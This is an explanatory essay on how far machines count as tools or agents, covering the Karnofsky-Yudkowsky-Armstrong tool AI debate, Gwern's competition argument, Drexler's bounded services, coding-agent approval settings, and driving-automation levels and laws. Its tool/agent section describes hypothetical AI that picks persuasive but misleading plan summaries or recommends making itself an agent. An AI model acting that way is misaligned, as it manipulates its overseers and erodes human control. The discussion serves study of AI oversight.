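People may sort machines consistently even if they have never read a definition of "agent". In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each person saw a picture and a short description of 13 of these and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

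Two questions measured mental agency: how far the thing could plan and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. Two others measured moral agency: how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

Among the AI systems, the Roomba had the lowest average for moral agency, at 23.20, and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving had the highest, at 54.58. A plate got 9.33 and an adult human 94.28. The Roomba's rating was statistically indistinguishable from a crab's, ChatGPT's from a cat's, and the Tesla's from a chimpanzee's. The averages suggest a wide spread rather than two separate groups, but they can't show whether individuals draw a sharp line. An average of about 55 could come from people who mostly answered near 55, or from a mix of people who answered near 0 and near 100.

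The moral ratings also don't simply follow how well people think a machine can plan. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest mental agency of the AI systems, at 39.42, but relatively low moral agency. The study described the Roomba as cleaning "without human help" and the Tesla as driving "with human supervision", yet people considered the Tesla more responsible, probably because a car can kill someone. One of the two questions was about harming a person, so the ratings may reflect how much damage a machine could do more than how it chooses its actions.

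### Whether the tests agree

If agents formed a natural class, tests based on different ideas should mostly agree on which machines are agents. Ice and liquid water, for example, differ in hardness, density and the ability to flow, so people using different properties to tell them apart would nearly always agree. The next table compares the tests of agency. Many of the verdicts come from applying a definition to machines that its source doesn't discuss.

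| What the test requires | Thermostat | Bump-and-turn vacuum | Mapping vacuum | Image classifier | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts (Russell and Norvig) | yes | yes | yes | yes, if giving a label is acting | yes |
| Its actions affect what it senses later | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Would adapt if its actions had other effects | no | no | to some changes | no | to some changes |
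| The same, counting its design or training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A goal explains it better than rules do | borderline | probably not | probably | arguably | probably |
| Bent's three requirements | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ferreira's five elements | no | probably not | unclear | no | yes |
| Models and compares its options | no | no | weakly | no | if it compares paths |

Several of these tests find real differences between machines. An experiment can show whether a thermostat keeps its rule when someone replaces the boiler, however "agent" is defined. But using the word "agent" to mark that difference is a choice of definition. Bent makes this choice openly, drawing the three requirements from recurring themes in earlier work and proposing them as a redefinition. Franklin and Graesser expected their own definition to fail "around the edges", because they thought that only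 mathematical concepts have sharp edges.

The tests come closest to agreeing about the two vacuums. Orseau and colleagues' method, Bent's requirements and Adlam and colleagues' conditions probably all separate the bump-and-turn vacuum from the mapping vacuum. This is some evidence of an important difference between them. But the mapping vacuum adds a map, a persistent record and the ability to plan a route all at once, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters.

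The tests give different results for board-game programs. A traditional chess program looks ahead from the current position, compares possible moves and picks the best. If it stores nothing between moves, it passes Adlam and colleagues' test but fails Bent's. AlphaGo's network, playing without searching ahead, fails both. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify both programs as agents, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a full account of how either one works.

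## What a gradual series implies for tools and agents

A chess program can print its best move for a player to consider, or it can make the move itself. The search for the move is the same either way. Most formal tests of agency examine how a machine chooses its actions, but people who debate AI safety have often cared more about who acts on the choice.

### Displaying an action or carrying it out

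In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his complaint that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. By his definition, both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, and leaves the decision to them.

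His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow, adjust or ignore that route. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could just as easily have displayed its top few answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could build nearly any software as a tool, because calculating an action and executing it are usually separate steps in the code. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He argued that an AGI that only displayed its conclusions would be extremely useful and far safer than one that acted on them. Some critics objected that an AI has to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself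 an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He added that people could later stop reviewing data-collection steps that had proved reliable. The tool would then be partly an agent by his definition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, disputed the claim about ordinary software in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). A computer reallocates its memory without anyone's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without displaying a suggestion first. People mostly notice the small part of software that communicates with them. Karnofsky's claim is plausible for applications that someone opens to get an answer, while Yudkowsky's is plausible for the much larger amount of code that runs in the background.

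Yudkowsky also denied that displaying a plan is a simple last step. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so any explanation a person could read has to leave almost all of it out.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this point in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan from a very capable AI might be a long list of emails, payments and computer commands whose combined effect nobody could work out by reading it. Users would have to rely on the AI's summary. If the AI chose summaries that people would later agree were good, a plan that changed people's minds could score very well. Users couldn't solve this by comparing several summaries and choosing the most accurate, because they wouldn't know what the plans involved.

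Armstrong did find one advantage in having people carry out a tool's plan. If the plan were to kill people one at a time, those carrying it out would stop after the first death or two, while an agent could keep going. Human involvement would give much less protection against a plan that looks harmless until it is too late to stop. He concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than a superintelligent agent.

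None of this is a serious problem for Google Maps, because a driver can see the whole route on one screen and a bad route usually delays the driver by a few minutes. Displaying a plan makes a system safer when users can check the plan, which gets harder as plans get longer and their effects spread further.

### The same thermostat with and without its wires

Karnofsky's distinction depends on what happens after the calculation. A commenter on an online forum illustrated this with an imaginary thermostat website. Someone reads the temperature and types it in, and the website returns a setting for the heater. The website does the same calculation as an ordinary thermostat, but it doesn't control the heater, so it no longer seems like an agent.

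Now suppose the person types in a new reading every minute and always sets the heater as the website recommends. The room stays about as warm as it would with an ordinary thermostat. The person does the job of two wires, one from the sensor and one to the heater, so the website's calculation controls the temperature again, with no change to its code.

Unlike a wire, the person can refuse to act on the output, for instance because a window is open. A tool is therefore safer than the corresponding agent only if people sometimes reject its output for good reasons. If a user examines only one in ten bad recommendations and catches 90% of those, she stops 9% of the total.

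### Disputes about vacuums and cars

In the comments on Armstrong's later post *Tools want to become agents* (2014), one commenter doubted that a Roomba vacuum is an agent merely because it adapts to walls and furniture. Another replied that AI textbooks treat the Roomba as a standard example of an agent.

In another forum discussion, a commenter called the Roomba barely an agent because its memory holds no record of how clean the room is, so it can't wrongly believe that it has finished. The commenter thought it just keeps sweeping until its battery runs out. An owner replied that his Roomba stopped sooner in small rooms, and someone else cited an interview as evidence that it estimates a room's size from its longest uninterrupted run. These replies settled a question about how the machine works, but not whether a rough estimate of room size is enough to make it an agent.

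People also disagree about whether robot cars are tools or agents. Some commenters consider them clearly agents, because a passenger names a destination and the car does the rest. Others would call a car a tool as long as it drives only when someone tells it to. They agree on what the car does, but the first group is thinking of the steering and braking, which the car controls, while the second is thinking of the decision to make the trip, which a person makes.

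One commenter concluded that the distinction lies in our descriptions rather than in the machines. People say that a printer's software "wants" to print every document in the queue because this is a convenient way to predict what it will do. But at least two of the differences behind these disputes are facts about a machine and how people have connected it: whether it compares possible actions or applies a fixed rule, and whether a person has to act on its output.

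| | A person acts on the output | The output takes effect directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Compares possible actions** | route display | driverless taxi that compares paths |
| **Applies a fixed rule** | thermostat website | ordinary thermostat |

The bump-and-turn vacuum belongs with the ordinary thermostat. Someone who calls the vacuum an agent because it cleans without asking could accept that placement, and so could someone who says it isn't an agent because it doesn't plan. We can choose whether to use "agent" for machines that act without asking or only for machines that plan.

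Some people also distinguish agents from tools by whether they depart from the job their makers gave them. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a robot that travels the world treating patients and writes new treatment programs as it learns how they respond. He wouldn't call it an agent while it practised medicine. If it started organising clean water supplies, it would seem a little like one, and if it gave up medicine to become a poet, he would be convinced. By this standard, a driverless taxi that only takes passengers to the right address isn't an agent, however well it plans.

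### The argument from small steps

We can get from a route display to a driverless taxi by gradually adding features. A navigation app that offers three routes could select the fastest by default, and then announce each turn as the driver reaches it. A car could take over the speed while the driver steers, then steer as well while the driver watches, and finally drive with nobody at the wheel. We can divide each of these changes further, for instance by letting the car steer on one street, then two, then three. Some people argue from such a series that the two machines don't really differ:

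1. A series of small steps leads from the route display to the driverless taxi.
2. No small step turns a tool into an agent.
3. Therefore, there is no difference of this kind between the two machines, and if the route display is a tool, so is the taxi.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), people usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher.

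The reasoning works equally well in reverse. If the taxi is an agent and undoing a small step never turns an agent into a tool, then the route display is an agent too. The two arguments have the same form and equally plausible premises, yet one implies that both machines are tools and the other that both are agents.

Philosophers disagree about where a sorites argument goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some think vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover, so one particular grain does make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making a word precise. Each way puts the boundary somewhere, so they hold that the series has a last tool, but which machine that is depends on the way chosen.

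A third group holds that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "this is a tool" is completely true of the route display, completely false of the taxi, and loses 0.01 of its truth at each of the hundred steps between them. On one standard calculation, the claim "if this machine is a tool, so is the next one" is 0.99 true at every step. Relying on it once lowers the truth of the conclusion by only 0.01, but relying on it a hundred times in a row leads from a completely true statement to a completely false one.

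None of these accounts implies that a million grains don't make a heap. Someone could accept the reasoning and conclude that vague words are incoherent, but then there would be no heaps, bald men or tall buildings, and no agents either. Loki exploits this kind of vagueness in a Norse myth. He bets his head and loses, but points out that the winner has no right to any of his neck. Nobody can agree where the neck ends, so Loki keeps his head, even though some parts of him are clearly head and others clearly neck.

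The second premise also has a problem that the heap argument lacks, because a small change to a machine can greatly change its effects, while adding a grain of wheat hardly changes a pile. For example, a programmer might turn a tool into an agent, in Karnofsky's sense, by changing a single instruction from "display" to "execute".

Even this boundary has a blurred region. Suppose a car displays a proposed route and starts driving unless the passenger objects within sixty seconds. Most people would say that the passenger decides. If the manufacturer keeps shortening the delay, she will eventually have barely enough time to read the route before the car leaves. She can object before departure as long as there is any delay, but that option stops being useful somewhat before the delay reaches zero, at a point that depends on the passenger and the route.

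Differences of degree can also be very large. A driver who approves a route makes perhaps one decision per trip. A program that picks a new driving action every tenth of a second would need 36,000 approvals an hour if a person had to approve each action. Nobody could properly review that many, so somewhere between those two rates a person can no longer supervise each action.

The argument from small steps does support a more modest conclusion, that any exact threshold is partly a choice. If engineers decide that a passenger must have ten seconds to object, they can explain why a tenth of a second would be too short and ten minutes too long, but they have no similar reason to prefer ten seconds to eleven. Standards and laws often have to pick such a number anyway.

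A label that fits systems at one end of a series may not fit those at the other. Karnofsky argued that because nearly all existing software can run as a tool, people should expect the same of AGI. But if software changes gradually as it becomes more capable, the fact that Google Maps is a tool is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Likewise, calling a robot vacuum an agent, as one textbook does, gives us no reason to expect it to resist being switched off, even if a far more capable agent might.

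### Why people keep giving tools more power

A gradual series of possible machines doesn't by itself lead anyone from building tools to building agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people towards agents. His argument depends on what customers want and doesn't require software to want anything. People want to be at their destination more than they want good directions, so a company that sells the trip has an advantage over one that sells a map.

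Speed adds to the pressure to remove human approval, and this pressure grows as programs get faster. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to find a good trade and a person takes another 10 to approve it. Removing the person cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10, which makes the process twice as fast. If engineers improve the program so that it needs only 1 second, removing the person cuts the total from 11 seconds to 1, which makes the process eleven times as fast.

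People may also contribute less as programs improve. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, the players mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program learns and calculates better if it can choose what to examine, how long to work on a problem and which data to collect next. This argument counts such choices as actions, which is a very broad use of the word. An image classifier that uses more of its computation on a blurred corner of a photograph is choosing what to examine, but it still only outputs a label. Choices like this can make a system more capable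 without giving it more control over the world. Gwern's argument is stronger when the system needs to run experiments, since having a person approve each one slows down the learning.

He also points out that any agent could act as a tool by choosing only to display information, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough training to learn when not to act. A buyer who isn't sure of that may reasonably prefer a system that can't act.

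Tools can have large effects even if they never become agents. Gwern describes drivers who follow navigation apps as appendages of the software, and mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 people drive to a city each morning by one of two roads. Each road has a narrow bridge, which takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars using it, and a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes. The bridge is at the start of the northern road and at the end of the southern one. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

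A navigation app then finds a side street that connects the two bridges in almost no time. A bridge never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so using both bridges is faster for each driver than using a wide stretch. The app correctly recommends this to everyone, and every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returns to one of the old routes needs 85. The app has added 15 minutes to everyone's trip, even though it only displayed information and each driver made a sensible decision.

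Armstrong suggested a different route from tool to agent, in which the tool itself recommends the change. If someone asks a very capable AI for the best way to achieve a goal, the AI itself may be the most useful resource available, so the best plan it finds could be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. It could recommend this without any desire for power, since it would only be ranking plans by how well they would work.

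Several commenters replied that this depends on the goal. They argued that a tool that has to produce one answer and stop has no reason to set up an agent that never stops, and that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The response was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. Google Maps avoids this problem because engineers narrowed the question to legal routes, by ordinary vehicles, on known roads. Doing the same for a request such as "cure this disease" would be much harder.

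Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can consider almost any action, including changes to their own role. A route planner is not one of these, because it only searches a network of junctions and roads. "Give me control of the car" is not a path through that network, and a faster search or a more detailed map wouldn't make it one.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post worried that people would keep adding small powers to a tool because each addition "seems like a good idea at the time". In a related discussion, a systems administrator described doing this routinely. He writes a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act on them with as little human input as possible. He said it took long experience and many errors to learn to do this safely, and that the results still surprised him.

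### Capable services with limited jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that even extremely capable AI can remain limited in what it does. He thinks of AI as a collection of services, each of which uses limited resources and time to perform a task for a client. His main example is translation. A system could translate better if it knew more about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, perhaps more than any human knows, but its task would still end once it had translated the text. If developers improved the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it used to make plans for the wider world would count against it.

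Drexler divides machines differently from Karnofsky. He counts driving a car as a service, though the car carries out its own decisions, and he describes agents as one type of product that can provide services. His concern is a system that has open-ended goals and keeps modifying itself to pursue them. A driverless taxi is therefore an agent by Karnofsky's definition and a bounded service by Drexler's.

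He also separates learning from performing a task. Each released version of an AI system can be fixed software. The developers can collect experience from thousands of cars, train a new version, test it and send it to the whole fleet, so a car can benefit from what happened on the road without rewriting its own program.

Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to give up control of decisions that have to be fast, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile. He expects them to keep control of long-term strategy, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options, and choosing from them may take only moments.

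Gwern's chess players show a weakness in this reply. They too chose from excellent options, and eventually their choices made the results worse. Everyone could see that the players were no longer helping because chess has a clear winner. When people decide where to build a hospital, they disagree about what counts as a good result, which gives them a reason to keep choosing even if the AI predicts the consequences better than they can. But they may come to approve its first suggestion every time, without really using their authority to choose.

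Drexler shows that a very capable system can still have a limited job, but whether people will keep the job limited is a separate question. He doesn't claim that services will stay safe automatically. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that anyone with access to advanced services could use them to build such agents.

### From route display to driverless taxi

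Driving supports Gwern's economic argument. Google launched Google Maps in 2005 and in 2009 began its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Waymo's cars now carry passengers in several US cities without a human driver. Delay was an obvious reason not to build a display that only recommended steering and braking. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 21 metres in the second and a half that a driver might need to read "brake" and react.

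But the change did not happen entirely by small additions. Around 2013, Google let some employees try cars that drove themselves on freeways but needed a person to watch the road. Videos showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. The company abandoned the idea and skipped to cars that needed no human driver. A car that still relies on an attentive person is about halfway along the series, but it can be more dangerous than a machine at either end.

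The taxis also fit Drexler's description. The program makes the fast decisions, while the passenger chooses the destination and the company chooses where to operate. California's regulators can restrict where the cars may drive. The software has become better at driving without taking on other kinds of work. Driverless taxis have not replaced the route display, which remains useful to anyone driving, cycling or walking.

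Both claims therefore pass this test because they concern different properties. Between the route display and the taxi, machines gained a great deal of control over how a trip happens but almost none over whether it happens. Someone who asks only whether tools have become agents would miss that difference.

### AI products up to 2026

Software based on language models has changed faster. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, at first only returned text. By 2025 several companies were selling coding agents that read a whole project, edit its files, run tests and try again if the tests fail. Other agents could click and type in a web browser to fill in forms or place orders.

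Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it, and he saw this as a reason to expect tools. The same model can suggest a command in a chat window or run it through a coding agent. But in practice this separation has also made it easy to turn tools into agents, because once a model can write a correct command, a developer needs only a fairly simple program to run it and return the result.

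The approval settings in coding agents resemble the small steps that the forum commenters described. Many agents ask the user before running a command. They may also let her approve one type of command for the rest of the session, then all edits within a folder, and finally everything. Each permission reduces interruptions, and she may stop supervising without ever deciding to.

The record is less favourable to Drexler's picture of many specialised services. Companies now sell one general model in many products, and researchers have also connected such models to robots. These products still mostly do bounded jobs in Drexler's sense, where someone asks for a program or a report and the work ends when it is ready.

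The limits on a general model differ in kind from those on a route display. A route display can't delete someone's files, because deleting files is not among the options it searches. A general model with access to a computer may be able to generate the commands to delete them, but its training, its instructions and the permissions the user has set prevent it from doing so. Engineers can remove these limits without building a new machine. They can also keep them in place as the model improves, but only if they keep checking that the limits work.

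## Where standards and laws draw the line

Standards bodies, regulators and legislators can't wait for agreement on what an agent is, so they have set their own boundaries between simpler and more independent machines. For example, someone in the driving seat of a partly automated car needs to know whether she may look at her phone, and if the car crashes, a court may have to decide whether she was driving.

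### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scheme is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It divides driving into three jobs: steering, controlling the speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. A fourth job, the fallback, is to take over or bring the car to a safe state when the system fails or reaches its limits. Choosing the destination doesn't count as part of the driving task. The levels of automation depend on whether a person or the system does each job.

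| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | person | person | person | not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | system does one, person the other | person | person | limited |
| 2: partial | system | person | person | limited |
| 3: conditional | system | system | person, when the system asks | limited |
| 4: high | system | system | system | limited |
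| 5: full | system | system | system | wherever a typical driver could manage |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front is Level 1. If it works together with a feature that keeps the car in its lane, the combination is Level 2. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

The last column is the operational design domain, which can depend on details as small as lane markings. A driverless taxi is Level 4 because its makers built it for certain places and conditions. If they add another city, the domain grows but the level stays the same. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, though it could still pull over in a blizzard that would also stop a human driver.

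### Who has to watch the road

At Level 2, a car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the driver has to watch for anything the system can't handle. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the car doesn't slow down, she has to brake. At Level 3, the system monitors the road and she may turn her attention to something else. She must still stay awake so that she can take over when the system signals, and respond to an obvious fault such as broken suspension. At Level 4 she could sleep, because the car can reach a safe state without her.

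The step from Level 2 to Level 3 also requires a mechanism to detect that the car is about to leave the system's domain and warn the driver early enough. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down her phone and understand the traffic, the system has to detect the end of its domain at least 300 metres ahead.

A driving system's reliability is a matter of degree, but SAE International doesn't allow fractional levels of driving automation such as 2.9. It describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", and states that no set of tests could conclusively identify a system's level. The level reflects how the manufacturer designed the system and what it told people to do, so two cars could behave identically on the same road and be at different levels. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still has a duty to take over, and a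 Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

The levels don't measure intelligence either. Some airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs far more capable software.

J3016 covers only road vehicles, but *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) adapts its levels to other machines. Under the adapted levels, a machine has high autonomy if it can perform all its planned functions under certain circumstances while its operator leaves it alone. A bump-and-turn vacuum on a household floor seems to meet this definition, which would give it the same grade as a driverless taxi.

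Fisher and colleagues distinguish such machines by the scope of their autonomy as well as its level. One robot vacuum might only cross a room and avoid obstacles, while another also schedules its cleaning around its owner's day. The second has a wider scope but not necessarily a higher level, and its level could even be lower if it needed help with the scheduling.

### Criticisms of the levels

SAE's own magazine called the classification "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021). One common complaint is that the numbers 0 to 5 look like a ranking, although SAE International denies that Level 4 is better than Level 3. It also acknowledges that the scheme combines two separate things, the division of roles and the conditions in which it applies. A feature that parks a car in an empty garage and one that drives a taxi across a city can both be Level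 4, so the level means little unless people also know the conditions.

A more serious problem is that the level depends on the manufacturer's intentions. In 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its software for city streets was at Level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. This was consistent with J3016, since Tesla required drivers to supervise. But as a Level 2 system improves, drivers have less to do and may stop watching, while the level stays the same. Around 2013, some employees in Google's test cars used their phones instead of supervising, though supervising was still their role.

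SAE International says that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about safety, and it calls the standard's levels of driving automation "technical rather than legal". Legislators have used them anyway, and some US states define an autonomous vehicle as roughly Level 3 or above. A revision of the international version began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

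### Software as the driver

US vehicle standards define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". In 2015 Google asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, how this definition applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car, apply it to the software, or treat the front left seat as the driver's position whoever sat there.

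NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. Nobody in the car could drive it, so the regulator thought it more reasonable to identify the driver as whatever was doing the driving.

NHTSA's answer applied only to the design that Google had described, and it left some requirements unresolved. One standard requires a brake that works "by means of a foot control", which assumes a human driver. NHTSA said it couldn't remove that requirement by reinterpreting a word, so Google would need an exemption or a rule change. Another standard requires certain indicators to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that they could be "visible" to the software, but it had no test for that.

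The letter covered how to build cars and did not address who is to blame for a crash. In 2022 NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards to allow for cars without a steering wheel, and in 2025 it announced plans to revise several other standards that assume a human driver.

Calling software the driver doesn't make it an agent in the legal sense either. In common law, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. A taxi's program can't agree to anything, however well it plans. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) still treats the law of agency as a useful guide to AI that acts for people, because human and AI agents raise the same problems. Someone who delegates a job may know less than the agent about what it is doing, and may not have made clear how much it is free to decide.

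### Britain's self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws a line close to the one between Levels 2 and 3. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a car must be designed to travel autonomously, and it must also be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government applies the test for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

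"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The government must set out principles for judging this, and they must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the existing legal benchmark for people. That benchmark is stricter than the average, which includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of average drivers therefore wouldn't by itself show that its cars met the British standard.

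The UK government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026 and invited comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They cover matters such as anticipating hazards and interacting with other road users. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government decided explainability did not need its own principle. The draft therefore focuses on how a car drives rather than how its software reaches decisions.

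Some approved cars will need a person who can take over for part of the journey. The UK Act calls this person the user-in-charge while the car is driving itself. It gives her immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she still has to be sober and hold a licence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if she chose to leave the car there.

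The car may issue a "transition demand" that she take control within a set period. The rules must make this period long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. She then loses her immunity, even if she hasn't taken over. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and she remains immune for any offence that results from its failure to do so.

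A company takes over the responsibilities that the user-in-charge gives up. Every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that ensures it keeps passing the test. If a car makes a journey with no one in a position to control it, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems. Using a driverless car without an approved system and a licensed operator will be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone. Some machines with other purposes are exempt, which might, for example, let a driverless sweeper clean a public car park.

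Most of the Act is not yet in force. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), Jones Day expects it to take full effect from late 2027. The part on passenger services came into force early, on 15 May 2026, and companies can now apply to run commercial driverless taxis. Waymo, Uber and Lyft said they hoped to start in London that year, as Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*.

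### Citing a car with nobody in it

California had driverless taxis before its police had a way to ticket them. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver.

State law already defined the operator of such a car, when nobody is in the driver's seat, as the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. This definition is awkward for traffic tickets. A passenger who presses "start ride" has no influence over a U-turn ten minutes later, and neither does an employee who put the car into service that morning.

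Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer instead of citing a driver. Officers have been able to do this since July 2026. The company must report the notice to the DMV, which controls the permits for driverless cars. Reporting to the regulator suits software errors better than a fine, which may persuade one person to drive more carefully. The same software runs in thousands of cars, so a single illegal turn may be evidence of a fault in all of them.

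NHTSA, the UK Parliament and California's legislators gave different answers about who the driver is, partly because they needed the word for different purposes. NHTSA had to apply design standards, and the software was the closest match for a driver. The UK Parliament treats the user-in-charge as the driver for most purposes, so that someone in the car still has duties such as staying sober, but exempts that person from blame for the driving itself. For their new rule, California's legislators needed only a company that could correct the fault.

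### What the EU counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of machine, so the line it draws doesn't depend on driving. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt once in use, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

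The European Commission approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in February of that year and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Under the guidelines, most parts of the definition exclude very little. A program has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that nobody exactly specified, even if someone typed in the input. Adaptation is optional. A thermostat has the required autonomy and influences its surroundings.

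Inference is therefore the main criterion. It covers machine learning and methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. It doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission also excludes basic data processing, classical rules of thumb for solving problems, and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

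An ordinary thermostat falls outside the definition because an engineer wrote its rule. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits is harder to classify. It resembles the excluded temperature forecast if it only averages the times when she gets home, but if it finds complex patterns in weather data, meter readings and her behaviour, it is closer to the energy-forecasting systems that the European Commission counts as AI.

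The core program of a bump-and-turn vacuum also falls outside. Its turns may be random, but people wrote the rules that produce them.

The mapping vacuum is the unclear case. The European Commission's guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as inference, and the vacuum searches its map for a route. It also builds a model of the room, whereas basic data processing involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling". But the guidelines exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula, and the vacuum's search is simpler than that. Long use of a method can also be a sign that it is only basic data processing, which could count against mapping techniques that are decades old. If the vacuum also has a trained program that recognises cords and pet waste, it almost certainly counts as an AI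 system.

The image classifier is the clearest case, since the European Commission names trained image classifiers as an example of AI. It is less clear whether the 1998 digit reader that compared ten weighted sums would count. It learned its weights from labelled pictures, as a modern classifier does, but the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, and any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve.

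A system's capability doesn't determine whether it meets the EU AI Act's definition of AI. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, might not count because it mostly worked by looking ahead and scoring positions, while an ordinary spam filter does. The definition has limited practical effect, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to carry no duties under the Act. Any duties depend mainly on how a system is used. Sorting holiday photographs brings none, but employers may not use AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle-safety laws.

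### What each line depends on

| Line | What decides which side a machine is on | Main reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 2 or 3 | whether the design leaves a person to watch the road | clear roles |
| NHTSA's 2016 letter | whether any occupant could drive | applying old design standards |
| Britain's self-driving test | whether the car can drive safely with nobody monitoring it | safety, and who is responsible |
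| California's notices | whether the car broke a traffic law while driving itself | finding someone who can correct the fault |
| EU definition of AI | how people built the system | deciding which systems the Act can cover |
| EU duties | what people use the system for | possible harm |

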